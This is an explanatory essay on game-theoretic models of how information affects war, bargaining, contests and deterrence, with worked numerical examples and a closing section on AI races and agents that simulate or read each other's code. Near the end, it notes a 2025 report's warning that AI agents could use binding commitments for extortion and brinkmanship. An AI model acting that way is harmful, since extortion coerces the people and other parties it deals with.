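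He found the same problem in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder to back down.

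In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces, and they knew how much their own army had improved. They could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

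A country can make its claims more believable by taking a risk that a weaker or less determined country would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But these signals work partly because they make war more likely, so they can replace one danger with another.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. If so, hidden strength explains fewer wars than Fearon's account suggests. It could still explain a case like Japan's, where the best evidence of strength was a plan that had to stay secret.

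### Wars that information would not prevent

Two countries can also go to war when they know everything about each other. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and that war costs each side 0.1. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.6 to hold back, and no division can give both that much.

Fearon thought that such advantages rarely cause war on their own, and that shifts in power matter more. Suppose two countries divide a prize of 1 every year, for ever, and value each year's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Country A would win a war with probability 0.3 if it were fought this year and 0.7 if it were fought later. War costs each side 1, and the winner gets the whole prize every year from then on, which is worth 10 in total.

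If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize this year, and from next year A will be strong enough to leave B with only 0.2 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave B 0.65 a year. It would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, which expects only 2 from a war now. But A would have a strong incentive to break the deal once it was stronger, and B attacks because it understands A well enough to predict this.

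### Unknown costs and unknown strength

In the three-case example, the receiver's secret is its chance of winning, which affects both sides because a higher chance for the receiver means a lower one for the proposer. A receiver might instead know something that directly affects only itself, such as how much a war would cost it. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) showed that this makes a large difference.

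Fey and Ramsay asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace if each side was always free to choose war. There are endless possible procedures, with different numbers of offers, mediators and deadlines, so they used a theorem called the revelation principle to cover them all. According to this theorem, any equilibrium outcome of any procedure is also an outcome of a simpler game, in which each side reports what it knows and has no reason to lie. If no such game always ends in peace, then no procedure does.

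When only the costs of war are uncertain, peace is possible. If both sides know that each has an even chance of winning, an arbitrator can propose an equal split. Both accept because war would cost each side something, and the arbitrator does not need to know how much.

But a procedure that always ends in peace must give a country the same share on average, whatever its costs of war. If countries with low costs got more, those with high costs would pretend to have low ones. A country can therefore gain from being more willing to fight only if the procedure carries some risk of war.

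When strength is uncertain, peace may be impossible. In the three-case example, the strongest receiver expects 0.6 from war, so it will accept peace only if it gets at least 0.6. Every other receiver must then get as much, or it would pretend to be the strongest. The proposer must get at least 0.4, because it could get that on average by fighting every receiver. These minimums add up to exactly 1, so an arbitrator could keep the peace only by proposing 0.6 for the receiver. A proposer making its own offer would instead offer 0.4 and risk war, which gives it 0.45 on average.

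If war cost each side only 0.05, the minimums would be 0.65 and 0.45, and no procedure could guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay point out that an outside power could make up the difference, here by adding 0.1 to the prize.

### News about the opponent

The proposer in the example learns either everything or nothing, but a real government usually gets a clue, such as a spy's report or the result of a skirmish. The political scientist Reed found in 2003 that a proposer is less likely to end up at war when it is less uncertain about its chance of winning, if its average estimate stays the same. In the example, too, if the receiver's chance of winning ran from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of from 0.3 to 0.7, the average would still be 0.5, but the risk of war would fall from 50 per cent to zero.

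But news usually changes the average too. Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015) studies a proposer whose chance of winning, *p*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The receiver knows *p*. The proposer sees one signal, which is good news with probability *p* and bad news otherwise, and then demands a share of the prize. Good news raises the proposer's average estimate of *p* from 1/2 to 2/3, and bad news lowers it to 1/3.

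Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1. The receiver gives in if *p* is above a cut-off *q*, which rises with the proposer's demand. If the proposer demands slightly more, it gains from every receiver that still gives in, but loses 0.2 whenever a receiver at the cut-off goes to war instead. These effects balance when the chance of peace equals 0.2 times the probability density of *p* at *q*, a measure of how likely values of *p* near *q* are.

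- With no news, the density is 1 everywhere, so the chance of peace is 0.2.
- After bad news, the density is 2(1 − *p*) and the chance of peace is (1 − *q*)². The best cut-off is 0.6, and the chance of peace is 0.16.
- After good news, the density is 2*p* and the chance of peace is 1 − *q*². The best cut-off is about 0.82, and the chance of peace is about 0.33.

| News | Share the proposer demands | Risk of war |
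|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Bad | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Good | 0.92 | 0.67 |

When the proposer learns that its opponent is probably strong, it demands less, but the risk of war still rises. A strong opponent would accept only a very low demand, so the proposer does better to demand an amount that only a weaker opponent would accept and risk war with a strong one.

Good and bad news are equally likely, so a signal lowers the average risk of war from 0.80 to about 0.76. Both sides also do slightly better on average. Fey's result is therefore about particular signals. Bad news may make a government more likely to fight than no news would, although gathering news makes war less likely overall. If the two sides' costs are equal, a signal lowers the average risk in his model unless their combined costs of war are about nine-tenths of the prize or more. When costs are that high, war is rare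 without news, and good news can make the proposer bold enough to raise the average risk.

The risk of war goes to zero as the number of signals grows without limit, but adding signals does not quickly remove the problem. Fey proved that for any number of signals, most of the possible news raises the risk at some costs of war, though these costs may have to be very small. With five signals and total costs below about 0.12, news has at least a one-in-six chance of raising the risk.

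When Fey added to the model an offer made before the skirmish, no receiver accepted it, even though settling then would keep the skirmish from exposing a receiver's weakness. The proposer knows that only weak receivers would be tempted, so it demands more than even they will accept.

Arena and Wolford (2012) had reached a similar conclusion in a model where a country chooses how much to spend on weapons and how much on intelligence. The country may rationally choose a level of intelligence-gathering that could make war more likely, depending on the signal it receives, than if it had gathered none. The players in Fey's model don't choose their information, so his result does not depend on a trade-off between intelligence and weapons.

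Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen showed in *Arms Races and War* (2016) that a better signal can also raise the average risk of war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs the proposer 0.1 and the receiver 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, with equal probability. The receiver then accepts nothing below 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3 respectively. The proposer gets a report of the receiver's cost, and a wrong report is equally likely to give either of the other two costs.

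| Chance that the report is right | Offer if the report says 0.1 | Offer if it says 0.15 | Offer if it says 0.2 | Average risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no information) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 11.7% |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0 |

A proposer with a poor report ignores it and makes an offer that every receiver will accept. With a better report, the proposer offers less to receivers that seem reluctant to fight, but the report is sometimes wrong. Better reports are wrong less often, but the proposer also trusts them more. In this example, a report that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the proposer's average payoff by about 0.036 and lowers the receiver's by about 0.047.

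Balsgaard and Jensen think Reed's approach is better suited to comparing crises with different levels of uncertainty, and their own is better suited to predicting how better information would affect a given crisis.

Fey reports that evidence from real wars is mixed. In a 2008 study of battles, Ramsay found little support for the idea that fighting ends wars by informing the two sides. Kaplow and Gartzke later found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. If new information sometimes encourages peace and sometimes war, a study that measures only the average effect could easily find no effect.

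### Paying to learn one's own strength

In the models so far, the receiver already knows its own strength. In practice, governments have to find out by holding military exercises, testing weapons or privately gauging how voters would react to a war. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) lets the receiver pay to learn its strength before the proposer makes its offer, and the proposer cannot see whether the receiver has done so.

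In the three-case example, learning is worth 0.05 to the receiver. If it costs more than that, the receiver stays ignorant and there is peace. If it costs less, the receiver learns, and half the time there is war.

The proposer's own offer gives the receiver a reason to learn. An offer of 0.4 makes an uninformed receiver indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when knowing its strength would help it most. At an offer of 0.5, which the receiver would usually be right to accept, learning would be worth only 0.0125.

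The offer of 0.4 happens to be best against both informed and uninformed receivers, but only because war costs each side 0.1. At other costs, the proposer treats them differently:

| Cost of war to each side | Offer to an uninformed receiver | Offer to an informed receiver | Risk of war if the receiver is informed | Value of learning if secret | Value of learning if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
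| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.1125 |

When war would be very destructive, the proposer offers an informed receiver more, because a small concession is better than risking war. If war would do little damage, the proposer instead makes a low offer that only weak receivers will accept.

If war costs 0.15, a receiver may want the proposer to know that it is informed. It could publicise its military exercises but keep the results secret, as Gibilisco and colleagues suggest. If war costs 0.05, the receiver would rather convince the proposer that it has learned nothing, but, like the owner of the used car, it has no easy way to prove its ignorance.

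Now suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15 and learning reduces the receiver's by 0.03. If the proposer expects the receiver to stay ignorant, it offers 0.35. Learning is then worth 0.05, so the receiver learns. If the proposer expects the receiver to learn, it offers 0.45. Learning is then worth only 0.0125, so the receiver does not learn. In the only equilibrium, the receiver sometimes learns and the proposer offers an amount between 0.35 and 0.45.

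| Cost of learning | Chance that the receiver learns | Offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.45 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 | 34% |
| 0.04 | 84% | 0.37 | 37% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

War is therefore most likely when the cost of learning is moderate, even though the receiver learns less often than when the cost is low. The receiver will accept a higher cost only if it expects a worse offer, so the offer must fall as the cost rises. The lower offer raises the risk of war by more than the drop in learning reduces it. Once the cost exceeds 0.05, the receiver stops learning and the risk disappears.

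If war costs each side only 0.05, the risk of war again peaks at a moderate cost of learning, but for a different reason. The proposer sometimes offers 0.35, which is meant for an informed receiver. An uninformed receiver expects 0.45 from war, so it always refuses, and the proposer accidentally starts a war with an opponent that would have accepted 0.45. The risk is 75 per cent when the cost of learning is so low that the receiver always learns. It jumps to almost 78 per cent when the cost is just high enough for the receiver to skip learning occasionally.

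These results depend on the receiver seeing the offer only after it has decided whether to learn. Gibilisco and colleagues note that a proposer who moved first could sometimes keep the receiver uninformed by making an offer good enough to accept without investigating.

They also found that greater uncertainty can make war less likely, though only under narrow conditions. The receiver must be unsure mainly about its own cost of fighting, not about who would win. The uncertainty must be large compared with the average cost of war, and the cost of learning must be moderate.

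Suppose the receiver expects 0.5 from war on average, the two sides' average costs total 0.15, and learning costs 0.05. If the receiver's possible war payoffs span a range of 0.88, it learns about 86 per cent of the time, and the risk of war is 71 per cent. If the range widens to 0.92, it always learns, and the risk falls to 67 per cent. The risk falls because the proposer's offer is so low that every uninformed receiver would fight, while an informed one may discover that its costs of fighting are too high.

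But some receivers in this example have a negative cost of fighting, so they would gain from the war itself. The strongest would gain so much that no bargain could suit both sides. Gibilisco and colleagues count uncertainty as high when the receiver's possible war payoffs cover a range of more than twice the average total cost. The same is true whenever uncertainty is high in this sense and the receiver is unsure only about its own costs. So this result does not bear directly on Fearon's puzzle, which concerns wars that leave both sides worse off than some agreement. In their model, when the receiver is unsure only about who would win, greater uncertainty never reduces the risk of war.

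Gibilisco and colleagues see some support for this last point in Tchaouchev's 2025 study of fifteenth-century cannon. Uncertainty about how well the new weapons worked increased conflict at first, and conflict declined as battles showed everyone what the cannon could do.

### Arming in secret

Countries can also create uncertainty where there was none. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modeled two countries that start with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. In a large class of models, each country has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

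A simple case in which only one country can arm shows why. Suppose the receiver has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, but can secretly spend 0.2 on weapons that raise the chance to 0.7. War costs each side 0.1. If the proposer were sure that the receiver had armed, it would offer 0.6, and the receiver could accept that offer without buying weapons. If the proposer were sure that the receiver had not armed, it would offer 0.2. The receiver would then do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4.

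In equilibrium, the proposer therefore cannot be sure whether the receiver has armed. The receiver arms two times in three, and the proposer offers 0.6 half the time and 0.2 the other half. War breaks out when an armed receiver gets the low offer, which happens one time in three. Each side gets 0.4 on average.

If the proposer could see the weapons, there would be no war, but neither side would be better off. The receiver would always arm, because arming would get it an offer of 0.6, leaving 0.4 after it paid for the weapons. The proposer would also have 0.4. The extra spending on weapons would use up all that the two sides saved by not fighting.

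Seeing a country's weapons does more to prevent war if its rivals can attack before the weapons are ready. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes a model he built with Alexandre Debs in which a country decides whether to make a military investment that would greatly shift the balance of power. If its rivals can see the decision perfectly, there is always peace, because the country knows they would attack to stop the investment and so does not invest. Preventive war over such an investment can happen only if the rivals are unsure whether the country has made it.

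## 2004 onward: when uncertainty provokes an attack and when it deters one

In many confrontations, such as when two armies face each other across a border, each side decides whether to attack without any offer to accept or refuse. Whether better information would prevent an attack depends on the motive for it. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, consider two motives for war that Thucydides listed. A leader may attack out of fear that the other side will attack, or out of greed because the other side looks too weak to resist.

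When players act out of fear, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive, and economists call their actions strategic complements. When they act out of greed, aggression by one side makes the other back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009) links fear to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to stay at his post. It links greed to chicken, the game the two truck drivers were playing on the narrow road.

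### Two peaceful countries that fight

In this example of fear, the table shows one country's payoff.

| | Other country holds back | Other country attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

If the other country holds back with probability *q*, holding back yields 4*q* on average and attacking yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. A peaceful country therefore holds back only if *q* is at least one half.

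Now suppose each country has a 60 per cent chance of being a committed attacker, which attacks whatever it expects the other to do, and the other country can't tell which type it is. A peaceful country then expects the other to hold back at most 40 per cent of the time, so it attacks. Two peaceful countries therefore fight and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back.

If both countries' types were common knowledge, two peaceful countries could refrain from attacking. If they did, a peaceful country's average payoff would rise from 1 to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, a gain of 1.2. Peace still wouldn't be guaranteed, because two peaceful countries that each expect an attack will fight.

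Committed attackers can have the same effect when they are rare. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country knows its own cost of attacking but not the other's. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20. Attacking a country that holds back brings a gain of 1, and being attacked while holding back costs 21. Only the 5 per cent of countries with costs below 1 would attack an opponent that was certain to hold back.

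But a country with a cost of 1.5 has to allow for that 5 per cent. Attacking spares it a 5 per cent chance of losing 21 and gives it a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1, for an expected benefit of 2. So it attacks, as does every country with a cost below 2. The chance of meeting an attacker is now 10 per cent, which leads countries with costs up to 3 to attack as well, and so on until every country attacks. This is the only equilibrium, although in 90 per cent of pairs both countries would rather hold back if the other did.

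The spiral stops before every country attacks if some countries have costs above 21, because those countries never attack. Half of all countries would attack if costs ranged up to 22 instead of 20, and a fifth would if they ranged up to 25.

Baliga and Sjöström find this kind of reasoning in Thucydides' account of how the Peloponnesian War began. Diplomats from Corcyra won Athens's help by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway, while diplomats from Corinth scolded Sparta for not acting first. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that such readings of history are subjective, and that fear, greed and honour were probably mixed in many leaders' minds.

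### Talk that calms and talk that inflames

In Fearon's bargaining model, announcements that had no direct effect on payoffs usually left the risk of war unchanged. Such announcements can reduce the risk when fear drives the conflict. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) let both sides say "hawk" or "dove" before they act. Each side wants the other to hold back, so both have a reason to say "dove" whatever they intend, and the word would convey nothing if everyone said it.

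In one equilibrium, countries send different messages depending on their cost of attacking. Countries with middling costs care most about matching what the other side does, so they say "hawk", after which each side knows what the other will do. If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each has shown that it is not a committed attacker. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both attack. Countries with low or high costs say "dove". When both sides say "dove", a high-cost country holds back and a low-cost one attacks. High-cost countries can risk being attacked because the middling countries, which would have attacked out of fear and made others more afraid, have identified themselves by saying "hawk".

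The next table applies this to the example with costs between 0 and 20.

| Gain from attacking a country that holds back | Committed attackers | Chance of peace without talk | Chance of peace with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0 | 83% |

As committed attackers become rarer still, the chance of peace approaches 100 per cent. In the first row, though, about a third of countries say "dove" and then attack. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as an example, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 and had no intention of respecting his treaties.

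Talk by a third party can make matters worse. In the version with costs up to 25, each country attacks a fifth of the time and the chance of peace is 64 per cent. The model can then include an extremist in country A who knows A's cost and can publicly call for war. Everyone knows he wants A to attack. He calls for war only when doing so will cause A's leader to attack, since otherwise it would only provoke country B.

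When B hears the call, it knows that A will attack. When B hears nothing, it has to consider that A may be aggressive enough to need no encouragement. Either way B is more frightened than before, and the chance of peace falls to about 13 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the extremist makes every type of leader in both countries worse off. His messages are public and informative, like the weather forecast that ruined the farmers' insurance. Neither country can gain by being the only one to ignore him, because the other will still react.

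### Greedy attackers

Information works the other way when a country is considering seizing a neighbour's oil field. Suppose it gains 4 by attacking a weak neighbour and loses 6 by attacking a strong one, and the two are equally likely. If it cannot tell them apart, an attack is worth −1 on average, so it never attacks. If it can, it attacks whenever the neighbour is weak, which raises its average payoff from 0 to 2 and the risk of an attack from zero to 50 per cent.

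The information helps the attacker and harms weak neighbours, who were protected while the attacker could not tell them from strong ones. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the neighbour is strong is below 40 per cent, so a report from even a fairly unreliable spy could be enough to start a war. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, reports a similar argument by Mark Bernard, that when countries cannot sign binding agreements, espionage may make conflict more likely because it exposes any imbalance of power.

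### Deterrence by doubt

A small country may not know whether the large power that threatens it is greedy or fearful. The greedy kind has the payoffs just given and attacks if the chance that the small country has weapons of mass destruction is below 40 per cent. The fearful kind wants to destroy the weapons before terrorists get them. It gains 4 by attacking an armed country and loses 6 by attacking an unarmed one, so it attacks only if the chance is above 60 per cent.

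If the small country is armed with probability 50 per cent and never reveals whether it is, neither a fearful nor a greedy opponent attacks. If inspectors reveal the truth, a fearful opponent attacks when they find weapons and a greedy one attacks when they don't. If the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, inspections raise the risk of an attack from zero to 50 per cent.

The small country can hide whether it is armed only because it is unsure of the large power's motive. If it knew that the large power was greedy, it would display any weapons it had, so silence would reveal that it had none. If it knew that the large power was fearful, it would invite inspectors if it had no weapons, so silence would reveal that it had some.

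Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite a report that he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. His ambiguity did not prevent the invasion of 2003, whose stated purpose was to disarm Iraq. In the example, too, no amount of doubt would deter both kinds if the fearful kind were more easily alarmed and attacked whenever the chance of weapons was above 30 per cent.

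Doubt can also reduce the number of weapons, because a country that is protected by doubt has less need of them. In the 2008 model, the small power decides whether to start a weapons programme. An illustration needs several numbers:

- Apart from the effect of any weapons, attacking is worth between −10 and 10 to the large power. Every value is equally likely, and only the large power knows it.
- Attacking an armed opponent costs the large power 10 more. Leaving one alone costs it 1 if the opponent's leader is ordinary and 12 if he is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, as one leader in ten is.
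- An attack costs the small power 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2.56 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary leader starts a programme | 100% | 33% |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 80% | 32% |
| Chance of an attack | 18% | 40% |
| Payoff of a large power that values attacking at −5 | −1.68 | −1.20 |
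| Payoff of one that values it at 2 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Payoff of one that values it at 9 | 1.00 | 5.80 |
| Payoff of an ordinary small power | −3.73 | −4.00 |

With inspections, an unarmed country faces an attack half the time, so every leader starts a programme. Without inspections, an ordinary leader usually doesn't start one. Every kind of large power prefers to have no inspections, including the kind that values attacking at 2 and would have used the inspectors' findings. By giving up inspections, the large power in effect commits itself not to single out unarmed countries. Like Schelling's bargainers, it benefits because others can see what it doesn't know.

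Although there are fewer weapons without inspections, attacks are more than twice as common. This is partly because some large powers attack armed countries that they would have left alone if they had seen the weapons. The small power prefers to be inspected because inspections prevent these mistakes.

The large power's preference for ignorance also depends on the cost of the programme. If it cost more than about 3, an ordinary leader would not start one even under inspection, so the large power would gain nothing from doubt. If it cost less than about 2.5, doubt would discourage too few programmes for every kind of large power to prefer it. Those that would act on the findings would want inspections, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive, which would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, would still prefer to do without them.

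### What each side knows about the other's knowledge

Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about what the other side knows or believes. It can cause war even between countries that have no doubts about each other's aims.

The two peaceful countries in the earlier example hold back only if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Now each country's spies have found out that the other is peaceful, but each country thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other's spies have succeeded too. A country whose spies failed will attack, because it still sees a 60 per cent chance of facing a committed attacker. Each country therefore expects an attack with a probability of at least 60 per cent, and attacks even though it knows the other wants peace.

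One more discovery would not necessarily help. Suppose each country learns that the other's spies succeeded, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the other has not made the same discovery. A country that has not made it attacks, for the reason just given, so both still attack. An inspection that both sides watched together would remove these doubts by making their peaceful aims common knowledge, just as the student's announcement made it common knowledge that the instructor would be late.

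In *What the Enemy Knows*, Chadefaux applies this idea to bargaining. He argues that rational states can go to war when their strength and resolve are not common knowledge, even if each knows the other's. For example, a government that has discovered its rival's weakness may make a low offer. If the rival thinks its weakness is still secret, it may refuse, hoping to appear strong. Chadefaux also shows that a second round of bargaining need not solve the problem, since his two-period game has no peaceful equilibrium when one side can be any of infinitely many types.

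This weakens the argument that countries could avoid war by sharing their information. They would have to share it openly, because if each government learned the same facts privately from spies, both might remain as frightened as before.

### How much the two sides spend on fighting

Once a conflict has begun, information affects how much each side puts into it. Economists model this as a contest, in which both sides spend money or effort trying to win a prize and neither gets back what it spends. In Wärneryd's main version, a side that does 60 per cent of the total spending has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

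Let the prize be an oil field that is worth either 1 or 9 to whoever wins it, with equal probability.

| Who knows what the prize is worth | Average total spending | First side's average payoff | Second side's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First side only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the bargaining example, war broke out only when one side knew more than the other. Here the same imbalance reduces the waste. The uninformed side spends 1, while the informed side spends nothing on a poor field and 2 on a rich one. The uninformed side therefore always wins the poor field and wins the rich one a third of the time. It wins two-thirds of contests overall but earns half as much as its opponent. Because it knows it will win mostly when the field is poor, it spends less than the 1.25 it would against an equally uninformed opponent.

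Because of this caution, the first side gains more from its information when the second side knows the first side has it. The information is then worth 0.75 to the first side, compared with about 0.52 if the second side suspects nothing and keeps spending 1.25.

The saving doesn't last if both sides can investigate. The second side can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.25 by learning the value too, which returns both sides to their original payoffs. If learning costs anything, both are worse off than if neither could learn the value, like people who overspend on early news in Hirshleifer's market.

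The result depends on the kind of contest. In *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, Wärneryd (2013) found that the informed and uninformed sides win equally often if the side that spends more always wins. If the two sides can value the prize differently, total spending may be the same whether or not they know each other's values. For example, if each side's value is independently 1 or 9 with equal probability, total spending averages 1.7 in both cases.

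Seeing what an opponent has already spent can help both sides. In one example, the prize is worth 1 to one side and 4 to the other, and both know this.

| Who spends first | Total spending | Payoff of the side that values it at 1 | Payoff of the side that values it at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.56 |
| The side that values it at 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| The side that values it at 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

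When the less eager side goes first, it spends little, and the other side sees that it can spend less too. The more eager side gains 0.5 by seeing its rival's spending, unlike Firm 2, which lost profit by seeing its rival's output. Wärneryd credits Baik and Shogren with showing that if the sides can choose when to commit, they choose this order.

In a race to build a dangerous technology, the waste can be neglected safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams that each consider a rival's success as bad as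 a disaster.

| Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing assumes it has an even chance of winning, and so has a lot to lose by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak will win only if its rival is weaker still, so it has less to lose. When both capabilities are public, the leader is careful if it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions if it is only just ahead.

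Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, traced part of this result to the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model luck matters too, so a team that is behind can still win. Publishing capabilities still makes close rivals reckless, but it also lets rivals with very different capabilities compete less. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the second effect is larger, and the race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the race for the atomic bomb, in which the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

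## 2004 to 2026: AI agents that can inspect or simulate each other

The governments in Fearon's account fight because they cannot prove how strong they are or cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. AI agents may be able to do both. An agent's behaviour follows from its code, so it could show a rival the code or hand over a copy for the rival to run. Its designers could also program in a promise that it cannot break. For example, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that people could trust an AI system with secrets if it had committed to erasing them. It also warns that agents could use such commitments for extortion and brinkmanship.

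### Running a copy of the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines whether agents cooperate more when one can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. Simple examples suggest that simulation can help or hurt.

Suppose an investor can give 10 to a software agent, which turns it into 30 and then either returns 15 or keeps everything for its owner. If she cannot check the agent, she expects it to keep the money, so she invests nothing. If she can first run a copy of the agent at a cost of 1, there is an equilibrium in which she runs the copy half the time and otherwise invests without checking, and the owner supplies an honest agent nine times in ten. The investor then gains 3.5 on average and the owner 15, whereas both get nothing when she cannot check.

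In the example of the two firms, being able to simulate firm 1 would hurt firm 2. If firm 2 could run a copy of the program that sets firm 1's output, and firm 1 knew this, firm 1 would write a program that sets output at 6 units. Firm 2 would then earn 9, as it did when it watched firm 1 directly, instead of 16.

### Programs that read each other's code

The outcome can be very different if both sides bind themselves by submitting programs that read each other's code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed this for the prisoner's dilemma. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use (cooperate) or keep it closed (defect). The table shows one programmer's payoff.

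| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

A programmer gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the programmers choose directly and meet only once, they both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose each programmer submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching alone, so this is a program equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Because the programs only compare texts, they avoid an endless loop of each predicting the other's predictions.

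This is the strongest case for mutual transparency, because cooperation needs no repeated dealings and no court. The two firms could cooperate in the same way if each submitted a program that makes 3 units when the other program is identical and 4 when it is not. The price would then be 6 and each firm would earn 18. If one firm deviated, the other would make 4 units, and the deviating firm would earn at most 16. Both firms do better than when neither could see the other, but their customers pay 6 instead of 4.

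Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to hold it down. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can always get 1, so there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time, which gives them 2 and 3.33. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so although reading code makes cooperation possible, the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

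They also have to submit exactly the same text, because one extra space would make the comparison fail even if the programs behaved identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. An earlier program by Oesterheld cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

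When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 1 per cent chance that the program cooperates without simulating anything, so the chain ends after 100 levels on average. Every program above that level then copies the cooperation. An opponent that always defects receives cooperation only 1 per cent of the time and gets 1.03 on average, less than it would have got by cooperating.

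Cooper and colleagues found that simulation-based programs can reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibrium payoffs if they share a source of random numbers, but not if each has only its own.

### Showing secrets only to those who reciprocate

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know all the payoffs. Private information is a separate obstacle, and players can sometimes remove it by proving their claims. If car owners could show buyers genuine inspection reports, the owner of the best car would show hers. Buyers would then think less of cars without reports, so the next-best owner would show his, and so on until only the worst car had no report. Economists call this unravelling.

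*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example of war in which unravelling fails because a country cannot prove its strength without also exposing a weak point. A proposer offers a receiver a share of a prize worth 1. The receiver is strong with probability 0.2 and weak otherwise. A strong receiver would win a war with probability 0.7, and a weak one with probability 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The proposer's best offer is 0.2, which a weak receiver accepts and a strong one refuses.

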